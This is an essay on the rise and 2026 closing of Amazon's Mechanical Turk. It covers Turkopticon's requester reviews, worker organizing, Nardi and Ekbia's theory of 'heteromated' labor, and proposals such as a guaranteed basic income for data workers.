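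In 2014, economists at the University of Minnesota tested whether bad reviews hurt requesters. They opened dozens of requester accounts, posted identical tasks from each, and used fake reviewer accounts to give some requesters good reviews and others bad ones. Requesters with good reviews got their work done faster than those with bad reviews or none. The researchers also found that reviews accurately reflected how likely a requester was to reject work.

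Workers noticed the fake reviews while the experiment was still running. Some thought Turkopticon was under attack and stopped working, while others spent hours compiling lists of the suspicious accounts. The researchers apologized, but two moderators complained to the ethics board at the researchers' university, which had approved the study. As far as Silberman knew, the board took no formal action. In 2014, Amazon made a tiny change to the code around requesters' names, which stopped the add-on from working. Workers wrote that they were "flying blind" without it, and Irani and Silberman repaired it within a day. Both episodes suggest that many workers relied on the reviews, and the second also shows how easily Amazon could disable them, even by accident.

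The reviews were flawed. Workers disagreed about what counted as generous pay, since $2 an hour might seem good to someone in India and terrible to someone in the United States. Some requesters reviewed themselves. Some workers threatened to post bad reviews unless a requester paid for work that both sides knew was poor. After a reviewer accused a graduate student of blocking workers, a worker published the student's name and contact details. The student received threatening messages, sometimes dozens in a day. Silberman eventually removed the details. Turkopticon gave workers some power over requesters, but it had no better procedure than Amazon for finding out who was right.

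### What Amazon did not have to do

Irani and Silberman had hoped Amazon would see how simple Turkopticon was and build its own version, but by 2013 Amazon had added no such safeguards. Bad reviews could not make a requester give a proper reason for a rejection or make Amazon hear an appeal.

Amazon did find Turkopticon useful. In February 2015 one of its customer service employees answered an inquiry from Rochelle LaPlante, an experienced worker, by recommending that LaPlante sign up for it. Irani and Silberman had already conceded that they helped to sustain and legitimize Mechanical Turk by making it safer to use. Silberman calls Turkopticon itself "heteromated", citing Ekbia and Nardi, because people did by hand much of what its software could not. Nardi's stricter definition also requires that someone else profit from the labor. Amazon arguably did, since volunteers supplied a service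 that it would otherwise have had to provide or do without.

Workers later led Turkopticon, which grew from a website into an organization. Before Mechanical Turk closed in 2026, Turkopticon got some account suspensions reversed and continued to host workers' reviews of requesters. A reversal could restore a worker's income, but it did not give other workers a right of appeal.

### Letters, guidelines and a say in the design

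Reviews helped workers avoid bad requesters but were a poor way to propose changes. In 2014 Niloufar Salehi and colleagues built Dynamo, a site where workers could organize campaigns. Some workers helped design it and co-wrote the paper about it. Workers used Dynamo to write detailed guidelines for academic requesters, which they hoped university ethics boards would consult.

Kristy Milland, who ran Turker Nation, also used the forum to organize a Christmas letter-writing campaign to Jeff Bezos. The letters were meant to show the people behind the service, not to demand specific changes. The line "I am a human being, not an algorithm" drew the most attention. Organizing anything more ambitious was difficult because workers came and went, forums split over disagreements, and some people feared that Amazon would close their accounts.

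Publicity could also hurt workers. Milland pointed out to Irani and Silberman that articles about "digital sweatshops" paying $1 or $2 an hour had attracted new requesters who expected to pay that little. The two researchers then refused to help with a story unless the journalist also spoke to workers. Portraying workers as victims had made them visible but had also advertised their low pay, which is a problem for any theory that treats exposure as the remedy for hidden labor.

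In a dissertation, Silberman recommended giving workers formal power over how a platform is designed and run. Silberman argued that people who depend on a platform for basic needs should count as much as its customers and shareholders. The dissertation also said platforms should let workers describe their skills and experience, encourage requesters to explain a task's purpose and answer questions promptly, and include a proper system for rating requesters. Silberman doubted that an outside tool such as Turkopticon could do all this and proposed a new marketplace to compete with Amazon's.

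Silberman saw a main danger that the marketplace's managers would favor requesters, as Amazon seemed to have done, because requesters bring in the money. To resist this, the marketplace might be a nonprofit, a company with a legally recognized social purpose, or a cooperative owned by its stakeholders. It would still have had to attract requesters who could pay less and take on fewer obligations at Amazon.

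### Was Turkopticon a cooperative?

Nardi, who co-supervised Silberman's dissertation, called Turkopticon a worker cooperative in 2015. In a cooperative, members own and control the enterprise. Workers wrote and moderated Turkopticon's reviews, but Irani and Silberman maintained the software and made the final decisions about it.

An incident from 2010 shows the difference between being able to protest effectively and having a vote. An economist persuaded Irani and Silberman to add code that collected earnings and rejection data from workers' accounts. They did not ask the workers, who objected when they found out. Irani and Silberman then apologized and removed the code.

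*Stories We Tell About Labor* supports part of Nardi's description. When a startup offered to buy Turkopticon, Irani and Silberman refused because workers had produced much of its value and it "was not ours to sell". The principle was cooperative, but the startup had approached the two founders, and they gave the answer. They called what workers did on the site "mutual aid", which describes the practice without implying ownership.

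Irani and Silberman were more worried about Turkopticon's designers getting too much credit. Journalists had called the site "Union 2.0" and presented its designers as rescuers of helpless workers, a story that Irani and Silberman call the "design savior complex". It left out the forums and the many tools that workers had made. A worker known as Miku had been running a copy of Turkopticon for when the main site was slow, and the founders learned of it only in 2013. Nardi's label at least gave workers credit for their part, though it describes who was in charge of the later worker-led organization better than who was in charge of the site in 2015.

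### Gender, race and class

In a review of Nardi and Ekbia's book, Irani accepts that Mechanical Turk heteromates people but argues that it "does more than heteromate" because it also separates prized innovators from menial workers along lines of gender and race.

*The cultural work of microwork* explains how this happens with a story from Stig Hammond, a technology blogger and manager. When an automatic email system failed, Hammond had a capable colleague, Wamique, sort the messages by hand. Hammond felt bad about assigning such "mindless work", and people in the office began calling Wamique the "Human API", after the term for a programming interface. With Mechanical Turk, managers could avoid this discomfort by sending dull work to strangers. The people left in the office could then think of themselves as creative equals.

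Irani compares microworkers to human "computers", who were mostly women. By the 1940s they were turning male scientists' formulas into instructions for room-sized machines. This work took considerable skill, but historians largely left these workers out of the history of computing.

Ekbia and Nardi had made nearly the reverse complaint in their 2016 paper *Social Inequality and HCI* (human-computer interaction), arguing that feminist and other critical approaches lack a theory of class and of how value is extracted from labor. Such approaches might show that technologists look down on microwork without explaining who profits from it.

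This is not quite fair to *Stories We Tell About Labor*, which came out the same year. Irani and Silberman imagine a worker who translates English into Italian from home, perhaps with parents who provide food and housing. A startup pays only for the finished translations, and investors then value it as a software company. The startup benefits from the worker's love of Italian poetry and the parents' support without paying for either. Irani and Silberman call this "salvage accumulation", the anthropologist Anna Tsing's term for turning value that people create outside capitalist businesses into assets for those businesses. This theory of extraction is quite close to Nardi and Ekbia's.

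The remaining disagreement is whether workers' low status helps cause their low pay or is mainly used to excuse it. If status is a cause, pay should fall when people start to associate a task with women or with poorer countries, even if the skill required and the supply of workers stay the same. Researchers could test this by showing requesters identical work with different descriptions of who did it and asking what they would pay. If class is the better explanation, pay should depend on bargaining power, whoever the workers are. A new platform competing for the same workers should then raise pay even if requesters' opinion of the work does not change.

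The wage evidence so far favors Ekbia and Nardi. Dube and colleagues could explain very low pay by how little workers responded to changes in pay, without reference to gender or race. Many of the people affected were also educated Americans, and nearly 58 percent of the most active workers had at least a bachelor's degree. Irani's interviews and observations at industry events are good evidence of how technologists thought about the work, but they do not compare the pay of different groups.

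But bargaining power may depend on gender. Silberman notes that some professional workers could not take ordinary jobs because they were caring for family members, were ill or lived in remote places. If most of the caregivers were women, gender would help explain why requesters could pay so little, and a theory based only on class would leave this out.

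## Whether machines end this work and what Nardi proposed for it

Nardi and Ekbia expected the need for heteromated labor to last. According to IFOW's summary, their 2014 article presents automation and heteromation as a pair in which "one technology fills the gap created by the other". In 2017 they called the contest between AI and people a "false battle", in response to a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that machines could take over at least 30 percent of the activities in about 60 percent of occupations. McKinsey also concluded that the full gains in productivity would come only if people worked alongside machines. Nardi and Ekbia replied that people already did, for little or no pay, and that the debate should be about the terms of their labor.

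A competing view is that microwork filled a gap in what software could do and disappears as software improves. Amazon suggested something similar on its sales page, telling customers that technology "continues to improve" but that people were still much better at jobs such as moderating content and finding duplicate data.

Both readings explain why Mechanical Turk existed, but they differ about what should follow its closing. If Nardi and Ekbia are right, the demand for cheap human labor should turn up somewhere else, while on the rival reading it should shrink. The latest of their writings, *Keynes's grandchildren and Marx's gig workers* (Ekbia and Nardi, 2019), traces the fear that human labor will become irrelevant back to debates as old as Marx. These writings all predate the closing by years, so applying the theory to 2026 is an inference, and Nardi may see the closing differently.

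### How Amazon closed the platform

Early in July 2026, Amazon said on its website that Mechanical Turk would soon stop accepting new customers. "Existing users will not be impacted by this change," it added, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Amazon's Mechanical Turk service now on life support*. Wheatley still expected a complete shutdown, which Amazon announced less than two months later.

| Date | Event |
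|---|---|
| 30 July 2026 | Amazon stopped accepting new customers |
| 25 August 2026 | News of the closing broke |
| 27 August 2026 | Amazon emailed workers |
| 30 September 2026 | Mechanical Turk closed |
| 30 October 2026 | Last day for requesters to approve work and pay bonuses |
| 28 January 2027 | Last day to see transaction records |

The last two dates come from AlternativeTo's *Amazon Mechanical Turk will permanently close on September 30, 2026* (2026). Workers would still be paid for finished HITs, but only if requesters approved them, so requesters would keep control over payment for a month after the platform closed.

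Amazon said in its notice that it regularly evaluates its services and had decided to close Mechanical Turk "following an assessment". The notice gave no other reason. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* points out that Amazon also did not say how many people still worked there. The usual figure of 500,000 workers comes from Amazon's product documentation, not a recent count.

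Krystal Kauffman relied on Mechanical Turk as a full-time job. She joined in 2015, when a serious illness forced her to work from home, and later became an organizer with Turkopticon. *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026) reports that only a fraction of workers and requesters saw the banner announcing the closing. Most of the workers she encountered heard about it from one another. Amazon's email two days later thanked them for their contributions and urged them to update their payment details. Kauffman answers the argument that workers simply chose low pay by saying that she "had no meaningful choice".

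Her account supports Nardi and Ekbia's point about obligations better than their point about lasting demand. Amazon could end a worker's livelihood with about five weeks' notice because it had never employed them.

Krista Pawloski, another Turkopticon organizer, wrote *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* for In These Times. She started working on MTurk in 2008 while on maternity leave and went full time in 2012, after losing her job, to care for her son, who has special needs. The closing did not surprise her. She writes that Amazon had been "quietly divesting for years" while Outlier, Appen, Mercor, Telus and Prolific took more of the market.

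### Whether software made the workers unnecessary

Some of the best evidence for the rival reading comes from the workers. Researchers in Switzerland found in 2023 that up to 46 percent of Mechanical Turk workers were using AI models to complete their tasks. The Next Web concludes that the gap between people and machines that had justified the service has closed. This is plainly right for some tasks. Pawloski's first job was tagging photographs with keywords, such as "sky" and "daylight" for a picture of a cloud. She said workers were "training the algorithm that would one day replace us", and current models do this kind of tagging easily.

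But the 46 percent is an upper estimate of how many workers used AI, and it does not show that requesters were happy with the results. The finding raised doubts about the quality of the data. Amazon also sold Mechanical Turk for running surveys, and a researcher who wants to know what people think needs people to answer. Workers in those HITs were never substitutes for missing software, and better language models only made it harder for the researcher to tell whether a person had replied.

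Pawloski told CNBC that some requesters in insurance and travel still relied on Mechanical Turk for data work and were scrambling to find other platforms. They would have had little reason to look for other workers if software could have done their tasks well enough.

Pawloski blames neglect by Amazon and competition from its rivals. This is informed opinion, since she campaigns for workers and was not present when Amazon made its decision. But it does explain why Mechanical Turk declined while other companies in the same business grew, which AI progress alone does not.

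Amazon also stopped accepting new customers for SageMaker Ground Truth and Amazon Augmented AI on 30 July, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. Customers could use either service to send work to Mechanical Turk's workers. Amazon was evidently pulling back from this whole line of business. It may have lost to more specialized firms or expected demand to fall, and its one-word explanation does not make clear which.

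### Where the work went

The market for labeled data has grown, The Next Web reports, and newer firms sell hand-picked workforces and expert judgment instead of answers at a few cents each. Mercor, founded in San Francisco in 2023, is among the largest. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) puts its value at $10 billion and its workforce at around 30,000 people, including lawyers, doctors, cooks and osteopaths. Mercor pays them by the hour to improve AI models in their fields, often for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, plans to increase the number of contractors "by many orders of magnitude".

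Other firms make similar claims. An article excerpted on the blog beSpacific reports that Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees, while Surge AI advertises Supreme Court litigators and platinum recording artists. There have also been job listings for chefs, archivists, private investigators, police sergeants and rental-counter clerks. These numbers are hard to compare with Mechanical Turk's because Mercor counts people who work in a given week, Amazon counted everyone who had signed up, and Scale AI's figure is a marketing claim.

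The shift toward skilled work changes who benefits, since demand for litigators does not help someone who used to tag photographs. The ADM+S interviews showed that low-paid general tasks still exist, but a person who lost an income on Mechanical Turk could not count on finding the same work at the same hours elsewhere, even if the industry as a whole was hiring.

The newer work fits heteromation unevenly, but in one respect it fits better than Mechanical Turk did. Data firms now recruit from law, finance and coding, where AI is advancing quickly, so automation may be displacing workers who then help build the next system. A lawyer who loses clients to a model and then takes contract work improving its successor would be a clear example, though many recruits may just be earning extra money alongside a job.

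In other respects, Nardi and Ekbia's description fits less well. Specialists at the top of this market are neither cheap nor hidden from customers. Firms advertise their credentials, whereas Amazon gave requesters a worker ID. The parts of the description that still apply are that AI developers depend on people they do not employ and that the developers own the result.

Expert work might also fill only a temporary gap in what models can do. Once a model has learned what the osteopaths know, its developer may stop paying for osteopaths. The two readings differ on whether such gaps will run out. So far, paid work has moved toward harder tasks as models became able to do easier ones. This favors Nardi and Ekbia's reading for now, but it does not establish that there will always be a harder task worth paying for.

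Companies can also get labels without paying anyone. Casilli (2025), in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of reCAPTCHA, a test in which website visitors identify objects in pictures to prove they are human. Their answers have helped improve Google's image recognition and Waymo's self-driving cars. Casilli calls predictions of "the end of work" premature, because digital platforms break work into pieces that people no longer recognize as work. Nardi made a similar observation in 2015 about the Google Image Labeler Game, whose players labeled pictures for free.

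If unpaid labeling counts as heteromated labor, the closing of a platform that paid for labeling is not evidence against the theory. But this makes the theory difficult to refute, since almost any contact between a person and a computer system could count as hidden labor. A fairer test would be whether AI developers come to need less input from people they do not employ while their models keep improving. Mercor's growth suggests that this had not happened by early 2026.

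### Heteromation applied to current AI

In a passage from their 2025 article that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center quotes, Nemer and Sobral argue that human labor "does not merely supplement automation; it animates it". They write there that ghost work is "not merely" a way to fill technological gaps or take advantage of low wages. They argue that it is sustained by global inequality, by platforms that devalue certain kinds of labor, and by stories about automation that conceal how much it depends on people.

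The article's abstract mentions no new interviews, survey or data set. The article applies existing concepts to examples ranging from training self-driving cars to moderating misinformation, with Mechanical Turk and Appen as its main platforms. Its claims about precarious conditions and low pay agree with earlier field research and the wage studies. Its claim that AI needs this labor to function is an interpretation of those examples, and it cannot show how much labor the next generation of models will need.

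Poverty and a lack of alternatives help explain why people accept a few cents for a HIT, but not why requesters want a person's answer, which depends on what software can do. Mechanical Turk closed in 2026 even though inequality persisted. The phrase "not merely" leaves room for both causes. The gap in technology may well determine whether the work exists, while inequality determines who does it and for how much.

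### What Nardi proposed

*Inequality and Limits* assumes that resources are running short and people will have to consume less. Nardi contrasts her grandparents, who grew about half their own food on a small Ohio farm, with her daughter, an emergency medical technician in Oakland who earned $11 an hour and could not live on it without her mother's help. Nardi wants modest living to become the norm and society to guarantee the essentials, including health care.

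Nardi proposes pairing heteromated labor with a guaranteed basic income, a regular payment people would receive whether or not they worked. People could then do digital work at home when it suited them, without depending on it for food and rent, and would commute less. She also wants the work to become more useful. People might contribute to citizen science or run services that bring food and medicine to the homebound, instead of producing personal data for advertisers.

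Nardi would fund the income from profits, which had grown much faster than wages. She would redistribute part of them through taxes, employee-owned companies and public benefit corporations, whose legal purpose goes beyond earning money for shareholders. The paper does not set the amount of the income or estimate its cost.

Nardi bases her view of the role of machines on the philosopher André Gorz, who argued that robots should do whatever work they can and that nobody should do useless work just for a paycheck. Gorz estimated that each person would need to work about five months a year. Nardi is unsure of the number but agrees with the logic.

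All of this rests on Nardi's view that a better labor relation requires the right "social and political project" rather than changes in the work itself. The Turkopticon campaigns partly support her, since workers mostly complained about rejections, pay and unanswered messages. Pawloski's memories are more mixed. She enjoyed helping to train AI to find brick kilns in satellite images, a way of tracking child labor, but content moderation exposed many workers to hundreds of disturbing images, including beheadings, and better pay would not make that work harmless.

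### Whether the proposal survives without the work

The basic income holds up best because it does not depend on anyone buying labor, and Gorz's argument for it gets stronger as work declines. He designed the argument for an economy in which output rises as labor costs fall. He reasoned that people can buy what such an economy produces only if their incomes reflect the amount produced rather than the work that went into it.

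Nardi's idea of pairing a basic income with digital work at home is more vulnerable. Kauffman and Pawloski were the kind of people she had in mind, one ill and the other caring for a child. A basic income would have helped both after 30 September, but it would not have replaced the flexible job. Nardi did expect some jobs to remain. She guessed that "autonomous" vehicles would need human help most of the time, perhaps from someone guiding them remotely. Her plan therefore assumes that heteromation continues even while robots take over what they can.

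Employee ownership would have given workers a say in whether to close Mechanical Turk, but it could not have stopped requesters from leaving for Mercor or Prolific. If an AI company needs few workers, giving its employees shares does little for the contractors it no longer hires. Tax revenue could reach those contractors, so taxes are the more important part of Nardi's funding plan if the work shrinks.

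Where the work continues, a basic income would let people refuse a bad HIT without missing the rent, but it might not raise pay. Casual workers on Mechanical Turk already had other income and still accepted low rates. A basic income could put all workers in that position, with less hardship but much the same pay per task. Raising pay would probably also require a minimum rate or more competition among requesters.

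### Who would bring it about

The 2017 book returns to these ideas in a chapter called "Utopias". Irani praises its call to take food, housing and care out of the market so that everyone can rely on them. The chapter's proposals include a universal basic income, automation, the use of data in farming, and a culture of repair. But Irani criticizes the chapter for arguing mainly with economists and business writers and paying little attention to movements already fighting for democratic control of technology.

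Irani objects especially to the book calling Indigenous movements "disconnected" and "doomed". As a counterexample, she cites Standing Rock, where Native people opposed an oil pipeline through media work, environmental reports and alliances with other movements. She also cites the Tribal Digital Village, one of the projects in which Indigenous communities build their own technology infrastructure.

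This criticism identifies a real omission, though it does not show that a basic income is a bad idea. A plan to redistribute profits needs someone with the power to make their owners give them up, and a better economic model does not provide that power. Data workers have had some success in organizing. Turkopticon helped more than 1,000 workers with mistaken suspensions, Pawloski writes, and it began supporting people on other platforms before Mechanical Turk closed. Kauffman wants legislation because the United States has no comprehensive federal protections for data workers. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which covers employment status and management by algorithm, gave member states until December 2026 to pass their own rules, but Mechanical Turk closed before that deadline.

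How much power such movements can have depends on whether machines can replace the workers. According to the subtitle of Pawloski's article, human labor "can also be used to halt" the rise of AI. That is plausible if developers cannot do without the workers, as Nemer and Sobral maintain. If developers can replace them, a strike by data workers would do the companies little harm, and former workers would have to seek a basic income as voters, alongside people who never did a HIT.
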